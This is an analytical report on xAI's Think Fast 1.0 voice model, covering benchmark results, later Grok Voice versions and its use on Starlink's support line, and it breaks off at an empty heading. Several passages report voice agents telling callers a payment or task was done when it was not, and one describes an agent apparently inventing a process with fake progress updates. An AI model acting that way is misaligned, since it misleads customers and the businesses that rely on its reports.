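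### When people made the calls

All three of these tests use synthetic or recorded speech. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis added a test with live callers, described in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). A paid participant carries out the same task in two calls, each with a different model whose name is hidden, and then chooses the call they preferred. Of the 35 scenarios, 15 require tool calls.

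Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes an example task in which the participant plays a new dental patient, gives a member number and asks for Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that time is taken. The model has to find the patient's record, check the diary and book the slot. It succeeds if the final booking matches the request. Mistakes along the way don't count against it unless they affect the final booking, but an unrequested second booking does count against it.

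The votes produce an Elo rating for each model, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. GPT Realtime 1.5 has a fixed rating of 1,000. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave Think Fast 1.0 a rating of 839, give or take 27, which placed it 15th of 21. The 161-point gap predicts that people would choose it over GPT Realtime 1.5 in 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(161/400)) ≈ 28% of comparisons.

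It also completed fewer tasks than any of OpenAI's full-size models, though more than the smaller "mini" versions.

| Model | Elo rating | Tasks completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 1,046 | 74.6% | 69.4–79.2% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 1,000 | 85.1% | 80.8–88.6% |
| GPT Realtime 2, high reasoning | 914 | 89.8% | 85.7–92.9% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 908 | 94.7% | 91.5–96.8% |
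| Think Fast 1.0 | 839 | 80.7% | 75.8–84.8% |

Think Fast 1.0 beat GPT Realtime 2 by 12 points on τ-voice but lost to it by nine when real people called, so τ-voice scores may be a poor guide to choosing a model. One possible reason is that the tasks in the live calls were easier. Booking a check-up doesn't involve a long refund policy, so strong reasoning helps less. Another possible reason is that real callers hesitate and change direction in ways that expose poor turn-taking. Grok Voice 2.0's results fit the second explanation, since it improved greatly on Full Duplex Bench and in the live calls but only slightly on τ-voice. However, it also got better at understanding speech, which could have had the same effect.

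Participants' preferences are a poor guide to whether a model completed its task. They liked Gemini best, although it failed a quarter of its tasks. Artificial Analysis notes that in some calls the model sounded as if it had done what was asked, even though the final tool call had failed. It also found that people tended to prefer models that replied quickly.

### DuplexWorld

The most detailed academic results for Think Fast 1.0 come from *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the company Centific and the University of Maryland, wrote 156 scenarios and used 144 of them to test five voice models. Each model attempted each of the 144 scenarios five times, then repeated the nine navigation scenarios five times without noise, for a total of 3,825 conversations.

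Most of the scenarios are phone calls to a bank, an insurer, a travel company, a healthcare provider or a logistics company. The simulated callers have all tried self-service already and been refused. The agent can't transfer the call. Unlike in τ-voice, the agent's instructions don't contain the company's rules, so it has to recognise when to look one up. Records can also change during a call without notice to the agent.

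In the other scenarios, called Pathfinding, the agent guides a pedestrian through a grid of streets to a particular entrance. The agent has a map and the walker's approximate position, but no tool for finding which way the walker is facing. It has to infer this from the conversation, because a walker without a compass can't follow "head north" and needs instructions like "turn around" or "keep going straight". It passes only if the walker is at the entrance when the call ends and took a reasonably direct route.

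| Model | Passed on a single attempt | Error rate on spoken credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Think Fast 1.0 | 49.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1 | 43.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 39.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1 Mini | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | 1.1% | 33.3% |

Think Fast 1.0 leads GPT Realtime 2.1 by 5.7 points. If its score is about as precise as the OpenAI model's, that lead has a margin of error of around five points, so it is probably real but could be very small. Artificial Analysis, using different tasks, found a similar lead of 6.4 points in its τ-voice scores.

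The lead didn't extend to every kind of call. In the travel scenarios, where the right answer is usually to change nothing, GPT Realtime 2.1 was clearly better, succeeding at least once in three attempts 93% of the time, compared with 65% for Think Fast 1.0. Think Fast 1.0 scored highest on this measure in banking and Pathfinding, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure it was better.

Neither model was reliable. Bhosale and colleagues calculate that the chance of passing the same scenario three times in a row was roughly half the chance of passing it once, or about one in four for Think Fast 1.0. A business that sees a scenario work once therefore can't assume it will work for the next caller.

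Think Fast 1.0 misheard more credentials, the details that callers give to prove who they are, than GPT Realtime 2.1 did, but it made up for this in other ways. It had the best score for moving a conversation forward without repetition, 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 3, while GPT Realtime 2.1 had the best turn-taking.

Pathfinding also measured how often the walker had to move without a confident instruction, for example to read a street sign and report back. Such moves made up 23% of the total with Think Fast 1.0 and 16% with Gemini, the two lowest shares. These two models were also the most likely to get the walker to the entrance. The weaker models lost track of where the walker was facing and used up the call trying to find out.

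The comparison may have favoured xAI because Bhosale and colleagues left every model on its maker's default settings. Think Fast 1.0 reasons by default, while GPT Realtime 2 defaults to low reasoning effort, and GPT Realtime 2.1 may do the same. The researchers logged xAI's model only as "xai-realtime", so their description is the only evidence for the version number. As in τ-voice, the callers had synthetic voices and were more patient than real people, and the tools responded at once.

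### Academic tests of other Grok models

Other tests that mention Grok used different versions, and their results are easy to mistake for results about Think Fast 1.0.

| Test | Grok model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| τ-voice, original paper | December 2025 service | 38% on realistic calls, first of three |
| Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | December 2025 service | 43%, fifth of six |
| DuplexWorld | Think Fast 1.0 | 49%, first of five |
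| EVA-Bench, original paper | None | – |
| EVA-Bench, later result | Grok Voice 3.0 | 74% for accuracy, first |

*EVA-Bench*, from the software company ServiceNow, has 213 scenarios about airline bookings, healthcare staffing and IT support. It is stricter than τ-voice. To pass for accuracy, an agent has to leave the database in the right state, follow the policy, stick to the facts, and pronounce codes and amounts correctly. To pass separately for experience, it needs good timing, short answers and steady progress.

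The extra checks lower scores considerably. GPT Realtime 1.5 completed 74% of the tasks, but only 47% of its calls passed for accuracy, mostly because it misstated something or broke a rule while reaching the right result. Think Fast 1.0's τ-voice scores would probably fall too if that test checked the same things. None of the 12 systems in the original paper passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience.

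In *EVA-Bench*, a French accent didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of any of the three speech-to-speech models tested. None of them was xAI's, though, and accents did worsen the performance of xAI's earlier model on τ-voice.

### Grok Voice 2.0

xAI announced the successor on 29 July 2026, three months after Think Fast 1.0. The leaderboard scores of the three versions show where each one improved.

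| | Think Fast 1.0 | Grok Voice 2.0 | Grok Voice 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 April | 29 July | 14 October |
| Big Bench Audio | 97.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Full Duplex Bench | 77.8% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| τ-voice | 52.1% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| Live tasks completed | 80.7% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Time to first audio | 1.25 s | 0.70 s | 0.81 s |
| Price per minute | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.08 |

Version 2.0 fixed Think Fast 1.0's main weakness, turn-taking, and nearly halved the delay before a reply. The 4.4-point gain on τ-voice is small enough to be due to chance, even with three runs of each model.

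xAI credits the better conversation to reinforcement learning, a method of training that rewards the behaviour the developer wants. It rewarded patterns found in real human conversation, and the new model speaks in shorter sentences and asks one question at a time. xAI also reports that the model transcribes speech 1.4 times as accurately as Think Fast 1.0, from its own test on thousands of short phrases in 24 languages. If that means 1.4 times fewer errors, a caller who had seven words misheard by the old model would have five misheard by the new one.

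On 5 August, with a week's notice, xAI switched the "grok-voice-latest" label to the new model and told developers that they didn't need to do anything. The new model cost 60% more, so a business that did nothing would have started paying more.

### Grok Voice 3.0 and its competitors

The next version, Grok Voice 3.0, brought the large gain on τ-voice. In *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), xAI, by then renamed SpaceXSI, calls it the world's most intelligent speech-to-speech model and says it set a new record for resolving customer support calls.

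Grok Voice 3.0 did not set the record on τ-voice. It scored 71.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5%. Some coverage still described the two as level, including *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report that largely relays xAI's claims. That is fair if it means the test can't show which is better. OpenAI's score comes from a single run, and the 2.9-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, by a rough calculation.

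The two models are also different kinds of system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes GPT-Live-1 as one model that both listens and speaks but passes harder reasoning to a text model. GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% on τ-voice with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the text model and 59.3% with Sol, another OpenAI model, on a low setting, so its score depends heavily on which text model a developer pairs it with.

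Grok Voice 3.0 was faster, starting its replies on Big Bench Audio in 0.81 seconds compared with 1.34. It was also slightly cheaper. Riley reports that a Big Bench Audio task cost about 2.5 cents with Grok Voice 3.0, 3 cents with GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 cents with GPT Realtime 2.1.

By mid-November the leaderboard looked like this:

| Model | Index | τ-voice | Live tasks completed | Elo rating | Cost per hour |
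|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1, high reasoning | 87.1 | 79.9% | 92.3% | 1,012 | $4.20 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 1,059 | $4.80 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 83.2 | 74.5% | 87.4% | 1,027 | $5.83 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 82.6 | 68.6% | 89.1% | 966 | $3.50 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 81.3 | 56.5% | 94.6% | 991 | $4.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 30.1% | 93.2% | 1,074 | $0.84 |
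| Think Fast 1.0 | 73.7 | 52.1% | 80.7% | 903 | $3.00 |

Think Fast 1.0 fell to tenth on the index and eighth on τ-voice in less than seven months. By then, Phonic, a much smaller company than xAI or OpenAI, had taken first place on both.

Gemini 3.8 Live, the cheapest model in the table, passed only 30% of the τ-voice tasks but completed 93% of the live ones and had the highest Elo rating of the seven. It looks like a far better buy than Think Fast 1.0 was for bookings and simple questions, though Think Fast 1.0 would probably still do better on refunds and plan changes governed by a long policy.

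A lower price per minute matters less than it seems, because failed calls are expensive. Suppose a call lasts seven minutes, each model succeeds as often as it does on τ-voice, and each failure costs $5 of a human agent's time. Think Fast 1.0 would cost $0.35 + 0.479 × $5 ≈ $2.75 a call. Grok Voice 2.0 would cost $2.74, because its higher success rate would offset its higher price, and Grok Voice 3.0 would cost $1.98.

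### Why scores from different months don't match

Artificial Analysis has changed its index twice, both times in August 2026.

| Period | Equal parts of the index |
|---|---|
| June to August | Big Bench Audio, Full Duplex Bench, τ-voice |
| August, briefly | The same three and live callers' preferences |
| Since August | Big Bench Audio, τ-voice, live callers' preferences, live tasks completed |

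The new formula changed the scores of models that had not changed themselves.

| Model | Index under the first formula | Index in November |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 82.9 | 81.3 |
| GPT Realtime 2.1, high reasoning | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| GPT Realtime 2, high reasoning | 77.2 | 73.6 |
| Think Fast 1.0 | 75.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 72.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 69.5 | 72.0 |

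GPT Realtime 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Think Fast 1.0 under the first formula and is 0.1 behind under the current one. GPT Realtime 2.1 and GPT Realtime 2 lost the most points in the change, partly because Full Duplex Bench, where both scored over 95%, no longer counts. Grok Voice 3.0 is 13.2 points ahead of Think Fast 1.0 under the current formula. Comparing Think Fast 1.0's June score of 75.7 with Grok Voice 3.0's October score of 86.9 understates that gain as 11.2 points.

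Scores can also change when the formula doesn't. *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Live took first place on 15 September with 82.6, when GPT-Live-1 had 81.5. By mid-October GPT-Live-1 had moved ahead with 83.2. Elo ratings change too, because they depend on how people vote on all the models. Think Fast 1.0 rose from 839 in September to 903 in November, and Grok Voice 2.0 rose from 908 to 991.

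τ-voice has a second version, whose scores aren't comparable with those of the first. In late November the Chinese edition of its leaderboard labelled the charts "τ-Voice 2.0", but the summary table below them still listed Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. A τ-voice score quoted from that page could therefore belong to either version.

### Newer models, and whether Think Fast 1.0 is still on sale

OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1 to developers on 19 November 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026). Developers can build it into websites, apps and customer service systems, and callers can interrupt it or add details while it is talking. Four days later, it was still not on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Grok Voice 3.0 appears to be xAI's newest voice model.

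Think Fast 1.0 is disappearing from public lists. It was on the English leaderboard in mid-November under its later name, Grok Voice 1.0, but a week later the only xAI model on the Chinese edition was Grok Voice 3.0. By then, xAI had also removed Think Fast 1.0 from its documentation. Developers may still be able to use it by requesting it by its full name, but businesses that depend on it should plan to switch to another model.

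## What does the model do at Starlink, and how well?

Starlink's phone line could provide better evidence about Think Fast 1.0 than benchmarks do, because its callers are real customers. But only xAI and Starlink have the call records, and the few figures xAI has published aren't fully consistent.

### Support before Grok answered the phone

For years, Starlink customers with a problem mostly had to submit a ticket through the app or website and wait for a reply, according to Tesla North's *Starlink Finally Launches 24/7 Live Phone Support* (2026). Rivera (2026) writes in *How to Contact Starlink Customer Service* that a reply should come within a few days, though some customers claim to have waited three weeks. Online tickets are awkward for an internet provider because a customer whose connection has failed may be unable to open the website.

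The magazine Fast Company analysed five years of complaints about Starlink to the US telecoms regulator, according to the trade news site Telecompetitor. About 36% of the complaints contained the word "support" and 28% the word "ticket". Many customers wrote that they got only automated responses and couldn't reach a person by phone. One family in Vermont spent five days offline after its router failed, because it couldn't get through the two-factor authentication needed to activate a replacement. People who complain to a regulator aren't typical customers, so these percentages don't show how common such problems were among Starlink customers.

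Starlink opened a phone hotline in the United States and Canada in 2024, at first only on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Central Time. By February 2026 the hotline ran around the clock and also covered Australia and New Zealand. The fair comparison for Grok is therefore a hotline staffed by people, rather than support tickets that take days.

### When Grok started taking Starlink's calls

Starlink began using Grok as a text chatbot for customer support in September 2025, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX’s Starlink Rolls Out Grok AI Chatbot for Customer Support* (2025). The chatbot was available first in the app, and ISPreview's *Starlink Add Grok-powered AI Chatbot to Support Broadband Users on Website* (2026) reported that it was also on the website by mid-January 2026.

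Grok then began taking sales calls. Tesla North's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Now Taking Your Starlink Orders* (4 February 2026) describes a US phone number, 1-888-GO-STARLINK, on which Grok explained the plans and helped callers order. Starlink promised that ordering would take less than two minutes.

It is less clear when Grok began to answer support calls. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026) reported this as new on 15 April, eight days before the release of Think Fast 1.0. But in December 2025, when xAI's earlier voice service launched, LiveKit wrote that Grok was already talking to customers "at large scale" on Tesla's and Starlink's support lines. Starlink may have tried Grok on some calls before giving it a public number, or LiveKit, which was promoting the service, may have overstated how widely Grok was used.

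Grok had been taking Starlink's sales calls for at least 11 weeks when xAI released Think Fast 1.0. The success rates in the launch announcement must come from calls made before the release. Starlink could have been using an early copy of Think Fast 1.0, which it helped xAI develop, or the older model for some or all of that time. xAI doesn't give the dates of the calls and credits the results to "Grok Voice", its name for the whole family of models.

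### What the agent can do

At launch, xAI described a single agent with 28 tools and hundreds of support and sales workflows, or sequences of steps for handling particular kinds of request. The 28 tools are enough because workflows share them. For example, the agent needs to look up an address both to ship a router and to check whether a new customer can get service.

xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026), a customer story from 19 August, gives the fullest description of the job. If a caller's equipment has failed, the agent runs diagnostics on it, looks up the replacement options, confirms the address on the account and ships the new part. It also answers billing and shipping questions and takes complete orders, including helping callers choose between a home plan and a travel plan. At launch, xAI said the agent could also grant service credits. By October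 it could also verify a caller's identity and issue refunds, according to 杨, who was relaying xAI's announcement of Grok Voice 3.0.

Starlink's Grok support system could already act on accounts before Think Fast 1.0 was released. Tech Times UK's *Starlink Users Turn to Elon Musk's Grok AI to Fight Rising Bills* (2026) cites SpaceX's progress report for 2025, which lists hardware diagnostics, replacement orders and service credits among the system's abilities. SpaceX's report doesn't appear to separate chat from phone support, so Think Fast 1.0 may be using tools that Starlink first built for the chatbot.

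xAI writes that many of the callers are older people in rural areas who prefer the phone to an app. That makes the job harder in some ways, since a caller may have to describe a blinking light on a router or climb a ladder to check a cable. It also makes the phone line more important, because these customers are the least likely to get help from a website.

A caller who wants to speak to a person can ask for a callback. According to Tech Newsday, the agent asks when the caller is free and in which time zone. In one test, a person called back within minutes of a complaint about the service. The agent introduces itself as an AI. It answers at once and, unlike the older hotline, doesn't require a phone number linked to an account.

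### xAI's figures from April to October

xAI has published figures for the Starlink line on at least four occasions. The second and third rows of the table come from the same page.

| Published | Calls | Handled without a human | Sales calls ending in an order | Orders per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April, launch of Think Fast 1.0 | – | 70% of support inquiries | 20% | – |
| 19 August, customer story, summary | 15,000 on a weekday | 60% | – | 3,000 |
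| 19 August, customer story, main text | About 20,000 on a weekday | About 70% | 24.5% in English, mid-20s overall | "A few thousand" |
| 24 August, post on X | Over 15,000 a day | – | – | Over 3,000, by phone and chat |
| 14 October, launch of Grok Voice 3.0 | About 20,000 a day | About 70% | One in four | – |

The customer story's summary and main text give different figures for both the number of calls and the share that Grok handled alone. Most likely, someone updated only one of them, but it isn't clear which is newer. The headline and the October figures agree with the main text, while the post on X, published five days after the story, agrees with the summary.

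The two call counts could also measure different things. Both would be right if 20,000 people call and Grok handles 15,000 of them alone. But that would be 75% of calls, more than either published rate, and the summary describes the 15,000 only as "weekday calls".

24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026) quotes the post on X as saying that Starlink uses Grok "to resolve over 15,000 inbound customer support and sales calls a day". The article takes this to mean that no human answered any of them, but xAI's own rates don't support that. At a rate of 60%, Grok would handle 9,000 of 15,000 daily calls alone, and at 70% it would handle 14,000 of 20,000.

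Only the April figures can safely be linked to Think Fast 1.0, and even those may include calls handled by an older model. By the time of the customer story, xAI had made Grok Voice 2.0 the default for developers and had tried it on Starlink's callers.

No outside audit of any of these figures appears to be public, and xAI and Starlink have the same owner. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that in June 2026 xAI put a Starlink engineer, Jack Garabedian, in charge of the team of experts who help train Grok. The Daily Tribune's *xai shakes up grok leadership* (2026) says that Garabedian had earlier worked on bringing Grok into Starlink's support systems, and that SpaceX was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A success story about AI at Starlink helped both xAI, which sells the model, and SpaceX, which owns Starlink.

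The figures may still be true, since a company trying to deceive its readers would be unlikely to print 60% above a text that claims 70%. But the Starlink director of customer experience quoted in xAI's story offers only general praise and no numbers.

### How many calls are left for people

The main text of the customer story gives about 20,000 calls on a weekday and about 10,000 "on weekends", which probably means on each weekend day. That makes 5 × 20,000 + 2 × 10,000 = 120,000 calls a week. The summary gives 15,000 calls on a weekday and no weekend figure. If weekend days are half as busy as weekdays, as in the main text, the total is 90,000 a week.

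| | Main text | Main text's calls, summary's rate | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per week | 120,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Share without a human | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok alone | 84,000 | 72,000 | 54,000 |
| Left for people | 36,000 | 48,000 | 36,000 |

In both versions of xAI's account, people handle 36,000 calls a week, and only the number Grok handles differs. Starlink's human workload becomes uncertain when figures from the two versions are combined. If the higher call count and the lower resolution rate are both right, people handle a third more calls.

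### What the sales figures mean

The conversion rate is the share of sales calls in which the caller buys. If 24.5% of sales calls produce 3,000 orders a week, Starlink gets about 3,000 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 12,000 sales calls a week, a tenth of the 120,000 total. The true number is probably lower, because the post on X counts orders "across voice calls and chat". If a third of the orders came by chat, the other 2,000 would imply only about 8,000 sales calls. So although Starlink first advertised the phone number for ordering, at least nine in ten calls now seem to be about something else, presumably support.

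The phone line is also a small part of Starlink's sales. Tesla North reports that Starlink doubled its customer base to 9.2 million in 2025, which means it gained about 88,000 a week on average. Three thousand orders would be around 3% of that.

A conversion rate of 20% or 25% doesn't show that Grok sells well. People who phone a sales line are already interested, and some of them would have ordered on the website if nobody had answered. Starlink's offers also raise the rate, whoever takes the call. In February it was giving new customers in parts of the United States free equipment and installation, and in the autumn it offered new customers in selected areas 30% to 50% off. Judging how well Grok sells would require the rate that human agents achieved with the same offers, which neither company has published.

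The rate also depends on what counts as a sales call. xAI used the term "sales inquiries" in April. The rate will be higher if it covers only callers who ask about a plan than if it also includes everyone who hangs up on hearing that they are talking to an AI. Someone who calls three times and buys on the third call could count as one sale in three calls or as one sale from one customer.

Conversion seems to have risen from 20% in April to the mid-20s in August. A better model is one possible cause, but Starlink's prices and promotions may also have changed over those months.

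### Why the share without a human stayed at 70%

When xAI announced Grok Voice 2.0, it reported an A/B test on the Starlink line, which splits callers between two versions of a system. xAI said the new model produced a "significant increase" in both sales conversion and support containment, the share of support calls that end without a human. An A/B test is much better evidence than a comparison between April and August, because both groups of callers see the same prices and have similar problems. But xAI gave no numbers for either increase, and in October it still reported containment of about 70%, the same as in April.

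The increase may have been too small to notice. Starlink gets so many calls that even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, or unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose a one-week test divides 108,000 support calls equally between the two models, and the older one handles 70% without a human. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 54,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. A rise from 70.0% to 70.6% would count as significant, and xAI could describe both as about 70%. Still, readers of a product announcement will probably take "significant" to mean "large".

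xAI may also have changed what it was counting. The April figure covers support inquiries, while Riley's account of the October figure applies it to customer calls in general. If a tenth of calls are about sales and Grok handles 70% of the others alone, its share of all calls could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, depending on how many sales calls go to a person.

A third possibility is that the summary's 60% was the older model's rate and the main text's 70% was the newer one's. That would fit the A/B test well, and would also mean that the 70% xAI claimed in April was too high or covered an easier set of calls.

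### A call without a human isn't always a solved problem

xAI has used two words for the same 70%. In April it reported a "resolution rate" and in August "voice containment". The containment rate is the share of calls that end without being passed to a human agent, whatever the reason. A resolution rate should count only calls in which the caller's problem was solved. A caller who gives up and hangs up is contained but not helped, so the resolution rate can't be higher than the containment rate and is nearly always lower. If the two really were equal at Starlink, every caller who didn't reach a human would have got what they needed.

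Repeat calls can raise the containment rate even when the agent is doing badly. Suppose a customer calls about a slow connection and hangs up without a fix. The same thing happens the next day, and on the third day the customer insists on a human, who fixes it. Two of the three calls ended without a human, so the containment rate is 67%, although the AI agent didn't solve the problem.

A law professor's blog hosted by Reason (2026) describes a call with an automated agent at another internet provider, Xfinity. The agent said it was running a process, refused to say what the process was, and announced its progress in 10% steps from 30% to 80%. Then the line went dead. The author suspects that the agent invented the process. Xfinity called back, but if it hadn't, a simple count of transfers would have classed the call as contained.

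The way Starlink's line works creates two more uncertainties. First, some calls may end with an appointment for a callback. If xAI treats only immediate transfers to a person as uncontained, these calls count as contained, even though a human then does all the work. Second, customers who give up on Grok may dial the older hotline, whose numbers Rivera still listed in May. Their calls to Grok would look contained unless Starlink matches them with calls to the hotline.

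For the same reasons, the 70% can't be compared with Think Fast 1.0's τ-voice scores of 52% and 67%, which count only tasks completed correctly.

Starlink could settle most of this with records that it probably already has, plus a survey.

| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of callers who make contact again within a week, by phone, chat or ticket | How many contained calls left the problem unsolved |
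| Whether the customer's equipment was online the next day | Whether a technical fix worked, without having to ask the customer |
| Satisfaction of all callers, including those who hung up | Whether people found the call acceptable, even when it worked |
| Human review of a random sample of credits, refunds and replacements | How often the agent gave something it shouldn't have, or refused something it owed |
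| The same measures for callers sent at random to human agents | Whether Grok does better or worse than the people it replaces |

The review matters because a wrong credit doesn't show up in the other measures. The caller is pleased, doesn't call back and never asks for a human. Needless replacements don't show up either. An agent that ships a new router to everyone with a slow connection will have a high containment rate and few repeat calls, even though many of those routers are unnecessary.

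The comparison with human agents matters because they also fail to solve some problems. An AI agent that solved 55% of problems on the first call and answered immediately at any hour might be a good replacement for Starlink's human agents if they solved 60%, but it would be a poor one if they solved 85%. xAI's A/B test compared two of its own models, so it doesn't show how either compares with human agents.

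### What customers and reporters have found

Independent accounts of the phone line are few and short. Rivera concludes that AI isn't perfect but that the line at least gets a customer's problem heard sooner. Press coverage has mostly repeated xAI's numbers. For instance, an article on the brokerage site Webull presents the August post alongside the April claims.

Customers have written more about Grok's text chat. It made news in November 2026 for giving discounts to people who asked. Starlink was raising prices by 10% to 20% for some existing customers while offering new ones large discounts. Jon Martindale, a reporter for the technology site PCMag, told Grok that this was unfair and asked whether to cancel and open a new account under his wife's name. Grok took £24 off his £80 monthly bill, according to Tech Times UK, and confirmed the discount when he checked again.

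Other customers reported similar results. One looked up the price at a neighbour's address and asked Grok to match it, which cut the monthly bill from $55 to $38.50. Another reported getting a one-off credit of $250. *Existing Starlink Customers in Canada Can Get 30% Off Too* (Blake, 2026) described the same trick for Canadians.

Martindale's discount, the discount for the customer who matched a neighbour's price, and the Canadian offer were all 30%. This suggests that the agent was offering a standard discount set by Starlink, rather than agreeing to whatever customers asked for. The $250 credit doesn't fit the pattern, but the only evidence for it is a social media post.

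These stories show that Starlink lets a Grok agent change what customers pay, and that some customers are happy with the result. They are weak evidence about Think Fast 1.0, because they concern chat and date from months after xAI had replaced the model. They also show why a business shouldn't judge a support agent only by the share of conversations it handles without a human. Martindale's chat apparently needed no human and left him satisfied, so it would count as a success on most measures, but it will cost Starlink £288 if the discount lasts a year. That may still be worthwhile if he would otherwise have cancelled.

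### Effects on Starlink's support staff

Neither company has published the number of people working in Starlink's support before or after Grok, and there are no known reports of layoffs there. Tech Newsday describes the AI line as an alternative to expanding the human teams, and xAI presents it as a solution to a staffing problem. Starlink needed people on every shift who spoke the right language and knew hundreds of plans and hardware versions. The main effect so far may therefore have been on hiring.

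If a call lasts seven minutes and a support worker spends 30 hours a week on the phone, each worker can take about 257 calls a week. The 54,000 to 84,000 calls that Grok handles alone would then take roughly 210 to 330 people. The calls left for humans would take about 140 people if there are 36,000 of them, or nearly 190 if there are 48,000. The actual number of people needed is probably higher, because the calls that Grok can't finish are likely to be the long and difficult ones.

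The estimate of the work that Grok saves is probably too high. Some callers who were never transferred to a person hung up without help, and others called more than once. An easy phone line also attracts questions that people would not have submitted to a ticket system.

Even so, the savings could be large. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour for a 40-hour week, 210 people would cost Starlink $168,000 a week. Running 120,000 seven-minute calls would cost $42,000 at Think Fast 1.0's list price, or $67,200 at its successors' list price, though Starlink may well pay its sister company less. Starlink would therefore have a financial reason to keep the agent even if it solved far fewer than 70% of problems, and its continued use of Grok isn't strong evidence that callers are getting good service.

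xAI has made a staffing claim about its own customer support. Writing as SpaceXSI (2026), it said that tickets had risen by 175% after it bought Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, and that it might have hired 200 more people if an AI agent hadn't done the work. That agent was Grok Bot, which deals with written tickets, so the number can't be applied to Starlink's phones.

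## What can go wrong when it acts on customers' accounts, and who is responsible?

Starlink's agent can grant credits and ship replacement hardware without human approval, so a mistake can change a customer's bill or send a parcel to the wrong house. xAI does not appear to have published how often such mistakes happen. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of research on such systems, notes a similar lack of data for another vendor, Yuma Voice AI. Yuma describes agents that issue refunds and change addresses after a spoken confirmation, but no independent evidence shows how often they act without authority or whether anyone can undo the result.

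The review also distinguishes between generating a tool call, sending it and finding out what it did. A correctly formatted request for a $15 credit may still be for the wrong account, break the company's rules or fail in the billing system.

### Acting on misheard words

Looking up the account catches most misheard account numbers, but it doesn't catch a misheard amount, because "fifty dollars" is as valid a request as "fifteen dollars". Think Fast 1.0 had a 14.4% error rate on spoken credentials in DuplexWorld, but that rate doesn't measure how often it then makes a wrong change to an account.

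The best evidence on wrong changes covers later models. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan et al., 2026) tested 14 voice agents on simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. Each caller made two to four requests, such as questioning a bill and then making a payment. The agents made exactly the right account changes on 54.8% of calls and met every requirement on 29.1%. A model listed as "Grok Voice" did best, meeting every requirement on 44.7% of calls, though its lead over Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live-1 could be due to chance. That model was probably not Think Fast 1.0, because the test accounts are dated 10 September 2026, when xAI's default was Grok Voice 2.0.

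A television in the caller's room hurt performance most, lowering the success rate across all the agents from 38.7% with no background noise to 8.6%. Street noise made little difference. Some agents answered the broadcast or mistook it for the caller's speech, which could be harmful if the agent is waiting for a yes or no. Grok Voice and GPT-Live-1 handled the television best.

Agents also did worse on calls with more requests, passing 56% of those with two and 24% of those with four. Sometimes a customer agreed to a change, but the agent didn't make it because the customer had moved on to the next request.

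### Confirming things that didn't happen

The simulated callers in this test considered 2,072 calls successful, but the agent had failed on 54.2% of them. A caller could hear the agent say it had recorded a payment but couldn't see whether it had recorded the right amount, or anything at all.

That figure combines all 14 agents, so it doesn't show how often the Grok model misled callers. Ray and colleagues had already found false confirmations in their τ-voice tests of earlier models. No count for Think Fast 1.0 appears to be public.

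An agent can also mislead a caller by relying on the wrong tool. In three of the billing tasks, the customer's bill was up to date but an instalment on a payment plan was overdue. One tool covered only bills and returned zero, and agents repeated that figure instead of checking the tool for payment plans. None of the 14 agents ever passed any of these tasks. A customer who gets this answer may miss another payment. The business could fix this without changing the model by making the first tool report both kinds of debt.

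Sometimes the agent takes the right action but says the wrong thing. In *EVA-Bench*, which included no Grok model, the most common speech errors were in codes, names and similar details. *EVA-Bench* notes that a caller can't tell from context that a confirmation code is wrong.

### Worse service for some accents

Accents alone lowered the score of xAI's December 2025 service on τ-voice's retail tasks by 18 points, but nobody appears to have run the same test on Think Fast 1.0.

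Cascaded systems have the problem too. In *EVA-Bench*, their task completion rate fell by an average of 10 percentage points with a French accent, and by 17 points for the worst-affected system.

A business can miss this if it looks only at its average completion rate. Suppose an agent completes 70% of calls from most customers but only 40% from the tenth of customers who have a particular accent. The overall rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%, close to the rate for most customers. To find the gap, the business needs test calls from people who speak the way its customers do, with results counted separately for each accent.

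### Impostors and persuasive callers

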